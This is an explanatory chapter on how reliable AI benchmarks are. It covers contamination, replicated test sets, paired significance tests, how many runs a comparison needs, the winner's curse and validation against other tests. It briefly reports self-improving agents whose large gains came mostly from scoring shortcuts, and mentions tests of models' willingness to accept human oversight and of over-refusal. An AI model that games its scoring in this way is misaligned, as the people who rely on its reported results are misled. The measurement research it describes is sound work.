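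It is less clear whether an irrelevant detail makes a problem harder. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Additions like this reduced scores by up to 65%. Schoolbook problems rarely mention a number that doesn't matter, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the small kiwis don't count. Giving the same altered questions to people would show how much of the drop comes from the misleading detail. Whatever the result, the altered questions test whether models can ignore distractions, which GSM8K mostly doesn't measure.

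### New questions of matched difficulty

Templates cover only a small fraction of possible problems, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Rebuilding the benchmark from scratch is a broader check.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-classification benchmarks. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photos from the original source, Flickr, taken from about the same period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. For CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures, they collected 2,000 new images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

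They divide the drop into three parts:

drop = overfitting to the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

Given the number of images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop in scores. To separate the effect of tuning to the old test from that of harder images, the researchers compared models from different years. If developers had mostly been tuning their models to the old test, later models should have gained little on the new one. But each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with 1.1 points on the new test, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was 1.7. The new images were therefore probably a little harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest images, they recovered almost exactly the original ImageNet scores. A small difference in how people select images can shift every score by more than ten points.

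Zhang and colleagues did the same for GSM8K. They asked human writers for new problems with the same mix of lengths as GSM8K, measured in steps. The writers produced 2,108 problems without help from language models. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any problem where the answers differed. After another review, they selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, and called the set GSM1k.

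They checked the match in three ways:

- People tried to spot the one new problem among four old ones, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 on the old set and 4.4 on the new one.
- Two language models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

Each check has a weakness. Problems that look alike can differ in difficulty, 14 people are too few to detect a modest difference, and the two old models were so poor at arithmetic problems that they had little room to do worse. But the checks' results agree, and several Claude models also did slightly better on the new problems, so GSM1k is unlikely to be much harder.

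Some models' scores nevertheless dropped by up to 8%, especially in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models' scores barely dropped at all. This unevenness distinguishes GSM1k from the new ImageNet test. Harder questions should lower similarly able models' scores by similar amounts, whereas contamination should mainly affect the models that saw the old questions. The models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that they had memorised part of it. Strict grading didn't cause the drops, since reading some models' badly formatted answers by hand made no major difference.

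A drop doesn't mean that a model had learned nothing. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved over half of the new problems.

### How well rankings survive

Recht and colleagues' results support the view that a benchmark need only rank systems correctly.

| Model | Old ImageNet test | New test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
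| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Models far apart in ability kept their order when scores fell by 11 points on the new photos, but PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared. Many ablations base their conclusions on gaps that small.

*ImageNot*, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, provides even stronger support. It uses noisy web pictures chosen only because the surrounding captions matched a category. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that model rankings were surprisingly stable between the two datasets. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, popular designs ranked identically on both, and each design's relative improvement over earlier ones was also the same. The second result is more relevant to ablation studies because it concerns the size of a gain.

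In that experiment, researchers trained every design from scratch on the same pictures, so no model had an advantage from its training data. The models tested on GSM1k were not all trained on the same data, and Zhang and colleagues found that many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems. An ablation that adds training data can likewise give one version of a system an advantage over the other.

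Whether a correct ranking is enough also depends on the decision. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes relative scores, which guide developers, from absolute scores, which someone might use to decide whether a system is safe to allow. ImageNet's relative scores were a good guide for developers, but scores dropped 11 points on nearly identical photos, so its absolute scores are a poor basis for approving a system.

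### Using the same test many times

In theory, ImageNet's rankings should have been less reliable. The usual statistical guarantees for a test set assume that nobody used it to design the system. For *k* systems fixed in advance and *n* questions, the largest error due to chance grows roughly with √(log *k* / *n*), so testing even thousands of systems adds little error. If developers choose each system after seeing earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, with √(*k* / *n*).

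Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 how this can happen. If a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers, the luckiest set will score about 55%. If the submitter then answers each question by majority vote among the roughly 500 sets that scored above 50%, the new set will score about 71% on this test and 50% on any other, even though the submitter never saw a question. A team that optimises against a benchmark also keeps whatever raised the score.

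Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that announces a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, which reveals much less information. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in the same year. Their program compares a system's results on the training data and the hidden test. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result; otherwise, it returns the test result with random noise added.

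ImageNet researchers did neither of these things for most of a decade, and Recht and colleagues still found little overfitting. The theory describes the worst case, and people who design image classifiers mostly try ideas that have some reason to work. ImageNet's original test set also had 50,000 images, whereas GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. By the √(*k* / *n*) rule, the same number of trials could inflate a GPQA Diamond score about 16 times as much.

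Hardt now thinks that benchmarks succeeded without a good theory of why, and that conditions have since changed. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that statisticians recommended keeping test sets locked away, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet. He no longer expects language model benchmarks that combine many tasks to produce the stable rankings of the ImageNet era. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view of AI benchmarking as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

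His remedy of equal practice before testing also works for an ablation. A team can fine-tune both versions on the same practice questions and measure the difference again. If the gain disappears, it probably came from familiarity with the task. But this test shows which version does better after practice, and a team that plans to release the system without fine-tuning may need to know which does better before practice.

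## Repeated runs and the smallest difference a benchmark can detect

A benchmark's score should change when the target capability changes, but not when the test is altered in harmless ways. Evaluation noise can hide a real change. An evaluation's resolution is the smallest true difference it can reliably distinguish from that noise. Researchers run many ablations to look for gains of one or two points, which a benchmark with a few hundred questions usually can't resolve.

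### Where the noise comes from

A score depends partly on which questions happened to go into the test. If a model can answer a share *p* of all questions of some kind, and the test contains *n* of them drawn independently, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The score will fall within about 3.5 points of the true figure 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

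The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them concern the same reading passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so the real error is larger than the formula gives. Miller (2024) gave corrected formulas for such clusters in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and urged developers to publish standard errors with their scores.

A model's answer to the same question can also vary by chance, because models usually generate text with some randomness. Switching off that randomness doesn't remove all of the variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same model twice with identical settings and no deliberate randomness, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. This can happen because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which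 can depend on the hardware and on what other requests are being handled.

With one attempt per question, the formula above already includes this luck. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the questions, never solves 20%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Its score on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.0 points. Unlimited attempts per question would reduce that only to 1.8, because the choice of questions causes most of the error. If the claim is only about those 500 questions, the standard error is 1.0 point with one attempt per question and 0.5 with four.

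The last source of variation is training. A model retrained with different random starting weights, or with the same data in a different order, comes out slightly different. Scores vary even within a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) saved 30 versions of a small model near the end of its training, and the versions' scores on ARC-Challenge spanned 1.7 points. Systems that improve themselves by trial and error also vary from one run to the next.

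| Claim | Noise that counts |
|---|---|
| This finished system beats that one on these 500 questions | Attempts |
| It would also win on other questions of the same kind | Attempts and questions |
| The method that produced it is the better method | Attempts, questions and training runs |

Ablation studies usually make the last kind of claim, often from one training run per version.

### Comparing two versions on the same questions

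A difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score alone. If two versions each scored about 80% on their own separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points. But both versions usually answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and mostly cancels out. Only the questions on which the versions disagree, a share *d* of the total, help to show which is better. When the true difference is small,

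standard error of the difference ≈ √(*d* / *n*)

When two models disagree on 10% of 500 questions, the paired standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.4 points. Kübler and colleagues note that for two models that score about 50% and disagree on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

Suppose two versions disagree on 50 of 500 questions, and the new version is right on 32 and the old one on 18. The gain is 14 questions, or 2.8 points. If neither version were better, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and 50 tosses give 32 or more heads about 3% of the time. Someone who ignored the pairing would find the gain barely larger than its standard error and dismiss it.

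A team can work out the resolution before running anything. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula:

smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d* / *n*)

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The next table gives the formula's results for three test sizes, along with the figures for separate sets of questions.

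| Questions | Separate questions, scores near 80% | Same questions, 10% disagreement | Same questions, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 500 | 7.1 points | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with their compressed copies on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest of the 16 differences was 3.2 points. A difference of that size is detectable if a model and its copy disagree on 5% of questions, but not if they disagree on 10%. They couldn't tell which applied because they hadn't recorded which questions each model got right. Storing the result for every question takes almost no storage and makes the paired test possible later.

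Dropping questions on which versions rarely disagree can reduce the compute such tests need. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times, with a little randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving these out nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the disagreements between the model and one compressed copy, and 89% of those with another. This works for detecting slight damage, but it is riskier in an ablation meant to add a new ability, because it can remove questions that the old version always fails, which is where a new ability would show.

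A difference below the benchmark's resolution isn't evidence that nothing changed. Suppose removing a component lowers the score by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.4. The 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.8, so the component could be adding nearly three points. To claim that it makes no difference, a team has to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) sets this threshold at 0.3 points on its rating scale, and calls two systems equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies within 0.3 of zero.

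### Signal and noise in small experiments

Low noise doesn't help much if every system gets nearly the same score. Heineman and colleagues therefore measure both properties of a benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models of similar size

noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last few saved versions of one training run

If a group of models scores between 40% and 50%, and the late versions of a typical run vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20, the 10-point range divided by half a point, because the averages roughly cancel. Measuring noise within one run is a shortcut for measuring how much separate runs differ. To test the shortcut, the researchers trained 20 more models, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. The noise within one run agreed well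 with both kinds of variation (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

They then tested how well small models predict the best training data for larger ones, using models of several sizes trained on 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models (60 to 750 million parameters) ranked the two in the same order as the billion-parameter models. They call the share of pairs on which the rankings agree decision accuracy.

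The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy, with an R² of 0.626, but neither did so alone. The researchers tried about 20 measures of spread and kept the one with the highest correlation, which may have inflated that figure slightly, although they report similar results with many of the others. For the smallest models, decision accuracy was about 95% on ARC-Challenge but only 61% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, compared with 50% for random guessing.

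They tried three ways of improving the ratio:

- Keeping only the best subtasks. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points.
- Averaging the scores of several late versions instead of using only the final one. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.
- Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. On GSM8K it went from 46% to 77%.

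The subject filter is a poor substitute for an item audit as a way to remove bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but about seven would be expected by chance. The filter also discards most of the subjects, so the test covers less of what people know.

The gain from using probabilities also needs careful interpretation. Decision accuracy measures how well a benchmark's ranking of small models matches its ranking of larger ones on the same kind of score, which is a form of reliability. A dataset that leads models of both sizes to assign higher probability to correct solutions may still not produce the model that solves the most problems.

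### Admission criteria for ablation tasks

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used similar ideas to decide which tasks to include in their evaluation. They were building a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages, and they tested each step of the process in nine languages by training one model with that step and one without it. Most of the nine languages had few good tests, so they checked 197 candidate tasks against four criteria.

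| Criterion | Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise during training | Rank correlation between training step and score | At least 0.5 |
| Low noise | Average score divided by its standard deviation across four models trained with different random seeds | At least 20, relaxed for tasks that require written answers |
| Better than chance | Best final score minus the chance score, divided by the noise at the end of training | At least 3 |
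| Stable order | Agreement between the model rankings at successive steps in the second half of training | None |

The researchers couldn't find a reliable threshold for stable order, so they only observed it. They kept 84 of the tasks.

The chance requirement excludes some tests that would pass the noise requirement. For example, models guessing on a four-option test would score about 25% with perhaps one point of noise, and that score-to-noise ratio of 25 is high enough to pass. But a test on which every model scores 50% with one point of noise could meet all three enforced requirements without distinguishing between any two datasets. Heineman and colleagues' ratio would reveal this because it uses the spread between models instead of how high the scores are.

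None of these measures detects an experiment that gives a stable but misleading answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the usual practice of training every small model with the same settings can give such an answer. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on the DCLM dataset and on a version of it with more near-duplicate documents removed. DCLM gave better results at one learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, but the other version did better at a slightly higher rate. Both results held for the error in predicting text and for the average of five benchmarks, and both came from three training runs with different seeds. Repeating the experiment at one learning rate would only have made researchers more confident in a conclusion that was wrong for the other.

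A team that trains a large model normally tunes the settings to its data, so a small experiment should predict which dataset is best after tuning. Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times smaller than usual. This makes the small models much worse, but their ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models of a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues ranked the datasets by the models' error in predicting text, and a billion parameters is still small, so the method needs more testing before anyone relies on it for benchmark scores or much larger models.

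### How many runs a comparison needs

The largest measurement of this kind of noise concerns AI agents that improve their own instructions. A language model with fixed weights attempts some tasks, then proposes a change to its prompt, its notes or the program that runs it, and keeps the change if the score rises. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran seven such methods 1,030 times in total on four benchmarks and tested each result repeatedly, which took over 2.1 million task attempts.

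They split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

variance of one score = σ² + τ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a finished agent's score across repeated tests, and τ is the standard deviation in true quality between agents from separate runs of the same method. Across methods and models, σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3 points. Retesting a finished agent reduces only the σ² part of the variance, so reducing the τ² part requires running the whole method again.

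The number of runs that each method needs before a true difference of Δ points becomes detectable is

*N* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

To choose a realistic Δ, Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on agent improvement. In these results, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run.

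On Terminal-Bench, where agents do jobs on a computer's command line, one score typically has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so σ² + τ² is about 16.8. Detecting a difference of 3.4 points therefore takes 2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 16.8 ≈ 22.8, or 23 runs per method. At about 43 million tokens per run, comparing two methods would take roughly two billion tokens before any final testing.

| Benchmark | Runs to detect 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points, with many retests per run | Single runs that pick the best of four methods |
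|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 | 33% |

Retesting helps most on Terminal-Bench, where it cuts the number of runs needed from 23 to three, because nearly all the noise comes from variation between attempts. On that benchmark, a results table with one run per method is little better than guessing, which would pick the best of four methods 25% of the time. Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, which a single run could detect, but Zeng and colleagues traced most of the largest gains to scoring shortcuts.

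These run counts are probably too low for many real comparisons. The experiments used a fixed set of 53 Terminal-Bench tasks, so they leave out uncertainty about how the methods would perform on other tasks. For a score of 70%, the standard error on 53 tasks is 6.3 points. The published margins are also probably larger than the true ones, since researchers tend to publish the methods that came out ahead.

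### The winner's curse

Picking the highest of several noisy scores also tends to pick the luckiest, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The resulting overestimate grows with the number of changes tried. Suppose a team or an AI agent tries ten changes that do nothing, and each test score has a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the best of the ten will look about 6 points better than it is. With 100 such changes, the best will look about 10 points better.

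Real candidates differ a little in quality, which helps less than one might expect. If their true quality has a standard deviation of *t* and the noise has a standard deviation of *s*, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is, on average,

real share = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

With *t* at 1 point and *s* at 4, the share is 1/17. The best of 100 candidates seems to lead the average by 10.3 points, of which 0.6 is real. Testing each candidate 16 times reduces the noise to 1 point. The apparent lead shrinks to 3.5 points, but 1.8 of those are real, three times the real improvement from single runs. The team can use fewer runs by testing every candidate once, retesting the leading few, and reporting only the new scores.

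Zeng and colleagues measured the curse in 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, eight for each of two methods. In each run, the method scored its candidates with one attempt at each of 18 tasks, so a single lucky pass raised a candidate's score by 5.6 points. The agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on these scores. When the researchers gave every intermediate version eight attempts at the same tasks, they found that the real change was between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2.

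Such a failure could mean that the methods never proposed anything useful, so the researchers examined the proposals separately. They had a model write 100 sets of advice for the agent and tested each set 160 times across ten new tasks. With the best set, the agent passed 57.5% of attempts, compared with an average of 49.2%. This 8.3-point lead could be due to chance. The standard error for 160 attempts is up to 4 points, so the best of 100 equally good sets could lead by up to about 10 points. For a better test, the researchers picked the best advice for each task and compared the result with a simulated pool in which all the advice was equally good. The real pool did 3.3 to 3.4 points better, so some of the advice helped.

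In another pool of 100 candidates, choosing between two by one test run picked the better one 49.7% of the time, about as often as chance. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%. An estimated 62% of the changes that a single test run would have accepted made the agent worse, but that estimate is uncertain by more than 40 percentage points either way. These experiments used one model and 11 tasks, and stronger selection might work elsewhere. Programs whose output a computer can score exactly, such as code that has to run faster, have much less noise, and Zeng and colleagues note that automated improvement has made steadier progress there.

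### Planting a known difference

Formulas for resolution rely on assumptions that may not hold, such as independence between questions. A team can test the resolution directly by making its system worse in a known way and checking whether its benchmark score detectably falls. This is a positive control for the whole experiment, as a reference solution is for the grading program. The team also needs a comparison with no true difference, to measure the test's false alarm rate.

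Kübler and colleagues checked their paired test with models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 25,282 questions. For comparisons without a true difference, they reran one model, ran it on different hardware and software, and ran it on a single processor. The test flagged none of these four comparisons, but it flagged all three models whose weights had only 4 bits of precision, a kind of compression that usually makes a model somewhat worse.

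One of those three fell from 57% to 18%, far more than compression should cause. A spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in the program that ran the model. Planted differences can expose faults in a team's own tools if someone knows beforehand roughly how large the effect should be.

According to the paper's abstract, the method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points. The evidence is one compressed model whose drop had a p-value of 0.025, so an equally good model would show a drop at least that large 2.5% of the time. The researchers tested 13 altered models, so one such result by luck wouldn't be very surprising. A drop of 0.8 points in another model is much more convincing, with a p-value of 0.00002.

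Testing a benchmark on planted differences of several sizes reveals more than testing it on a single large one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares this to checking a laboratory scale with known weights. He trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all, and tested whether their behaviour changed on questions about topics such as accepting human oversight. Two samples from the same model showed no difference, as they should, and the test could detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models, not the AI judge, so adding questions would help the test detect smaller differences more than finding a better judge would. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change even though two of the seven clearly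 did.

Known differences don't always come out at the expected size. In the earlier study of output quality, Kaplan included two versions of a model that stopped calculating partway through its layers. Previous tests had put their losses at 0.59 and 1.05 rating points. The new test ranked the two losses correctly but measured each at about twice its previous size. Kaplan attributes this to new types of problem and a different way of choosing the model's words. A team could trust such a test to rank the versions, but not to measure how much worse one is than another.

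The planted difference should be about as large as the gain the team hopes to find. The team can create it by, for example, having a weaker model answer a random share of the questions. If the weaker model scores 30 points lower, having it answer 10% of the questions should lower the overall score by 3 points on average. If the benchmark can't reliably detect that drop, the team can't rely on it to detect a 3-point gain.

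### Precise and wrong

Kaplan's study also shows that a well-calibrated test can miss a real effect. One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse after training on three-quarters harmful advice than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. Asking more questions with reasoning on would have measured the almost unchanged behaviour more precisely, but would not have revealed the effect.

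Collecting more questions reduces only the noise that comes from questions. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its replies into actions, and some models work better with particular scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably 22 agent benchmarks rank their entrants, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves, because most benchmarks had tried only two or three scaffolds. Where the small number of scaffolds was the main limit on reliability, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097.

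A planted difference can't rule out an artefact either, because a benchmark that detects a 3-point loss of ability may detect a 3-point gain in answer format just as well. In the invented example, where the grading program rejected correct answers in the wrong format, a test with a million maths problems would have a standard error of about 0.05 points, but the change that only taught the model the format would still come out six points ahead.

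## Comparison with other tests and with real outcomes

Evidence about what a score measures also has to come from outside the benchmark, from other tests and from results that matter in practice. In the invented example, a maths test graded differently would expose the strict grading program, but adding more questions to the benchmark would not.

### Traits and methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a combination of a trait, which is what the test is supposed to measure, and a method, such as its question format and grading. Two tests can agree because they share a trait or because they share a method. To find out which, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

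Suppose a researcher tests 40 language models on school maths and on history. Each subject has a multiple-choice test and a test with written answers, which another language model grades. The table gives invented correlations between the scores.

| | Maths, multiple choice | History, multiple choice | Maths, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, multiple choice | 0.70 | | |
| Maths, written | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
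| History, written | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The two maths tests correlate 0.55 and the two history tests 0.50, which is convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also require these correlations to be higher than those between tests that share neither subject nor format (0.30 and 0.25), and they are. However, the correlations should also be higher than those between tests that share only a format, which are 0.70 and 0.75, so the tests fail this requirement. A model's multiple-choice maths score predicts its multiple-choice history score better than it predicts its written maths score. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also require the traits to show the same pattern of correlations whichever method measures them.

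Campbell and Fiske found that measures of different traits using the same method often correlated more strongly than measures of the same trait using different methods. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. A classic case is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another but 0.36 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

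### Benchmarks that share a format

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* adapted this approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. Nobody has built a benchmark for every combination of concept and format, so it grouped the existing benchmarks by concept and compared the average correlation within groups with the average between groups.

Scores on knowledge tests agreed with scores on reasoning tests about as well as scores within each group agreed with one another. A high score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

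For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. The exact ratio is uncertain because refusal tests typically use a language model as judge, which makes it hard to separate the effects of concept and format.

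The bias benchmarks had the same problem. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on one benchmark agreed more closely than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks did.

### Safety scores that track capability

Safety tests especially need discriminant evidence, because a developer could present a general improvement in ability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many tests would allow a developer to do this. Their capability score was the weighted combination of 12 capability benchmarks that varied most across 26 chat models, and it accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' scores. They correlated it with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

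| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
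| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like capability tests. TruthfulQA also correlated 0.83 with training compute, so a developer could expect a higher TruthfulQA score just from training a bigger model.

If a test's scores correlate highly with general ability, a better score is poor evidence that a safety technique did more than improve that ability. The test could still be useful, since recognising a moral problem may require general ability. A low correlation isn't enough to validate a test, because random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

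Ren and colleagues' example of the Brier score is particularly relevant to ablation studies. The score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, and it is a common measure of how reliable a model's stated confidence is. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.955, which makes it misleading for comparing them. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may work for comparing techniques on one model.

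Their models date from 2024 or earlier, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found a similar pattern in 2026. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, sometimes negatively. Results from safety tests with the same stated aim also often disagreed. Correlations among refusal tests, and among bias tests, were frequently near zero or negative.

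*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't expect safety benchmarks to agree, because they cover different kinds of harm instead of one ability. A model might refuse to write malware and still reveal private data. If the paper is right, low correlations between these benchmarks don't suggest that they are bad tests, but a team also can't claim to have improved "safety" based on only one of them.

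Discriminant evidence for refusal and over-refusal tests came out as intended. Researchers introduced over-refusal tests to catch models that refuse harmless requests, and models that score well on one kind of test tend to score badly on the other. A team that optimises against both can't improve its results by making the model refuse everything.

### What BBQ measures

BBQ is often the only social bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered.

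林's *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (September 2026), a Chinese-language news article, reports on Stanford research that found some bias tests to be closer to reading comprehension tests, and gives BBQ as its example. A biased model that is good at spotting trick questions can choose "not answerable" and look unbiased, while an unbiased model that misses the trick can look biased. The research appears to be *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, whose authors include both researchers quoted in the article.

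In the paper, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (difference in average correlation 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). *BenchMIRT*, an analysis of 100 models by the Allen Institute for AI, also found that BBQ scores followed general reasoning much more closely than safety.

The 0.15 difference is less specific to reasoning than it seems. Bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another, so almost any test that needs some ability could correlate better with reasoning than with other bias benchmarks. The researchers also did not control for general ability, which raises scores on most tests. There is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends partly on general ability, but it doesn't show whether that ability is better described as "reasoning" or "reading comprehension".

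It helps to score BBQ's unanswerable questions separately from its answerable ones, in which the text supplies the missing information. In Ren and colleagues' results, scores on the answerable questions correlated 0.77 with capability, and scores on the unanswerable ones correlated −0.37. BBQ includes the answerable questions as a comparison for the others, but the accuracy figure in the 2026 paper averages the two. A gain in that average could come entirely from better reading of the answerable questions.

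### Finding abilities in a table of scores

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities that could explain the correlations in a whole table of scores. In the simplest version, with each test's scores rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,

score = λ × *g* + *e*

Here *g* is the model's general ability, λ is the test's loading (how strongly its scores depend on *g*), and *e* is everything specific to that test, including noise. If this equation holds, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. If two maths tests with those loadings correlate at 0.85, they must have something else in common, and the researcher can add a second factor to represent it.

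Item response models apply a similar idea to single questions. In a simple version,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and the e on the right is the mathematical constant (about 2.718). A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance.

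*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* used this formula to test whether two benchmarks measure different abilities. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once assuming each model has a single ability for both benchmarks and once assuming it has a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 for pairs of one knowledge test and one reasoning test, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests. The improvement for refusal and over-refusal was 0.062.

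*BenchMIRT* estimates several abilities for each model and how much each question depends on them. Ai2 fitted it to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using any information about what each benchmark was for. Every fit produced two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning. The method also found differences within benchmarks. For example, HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, but its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, depended much less on the safety dimension than its other questions did.

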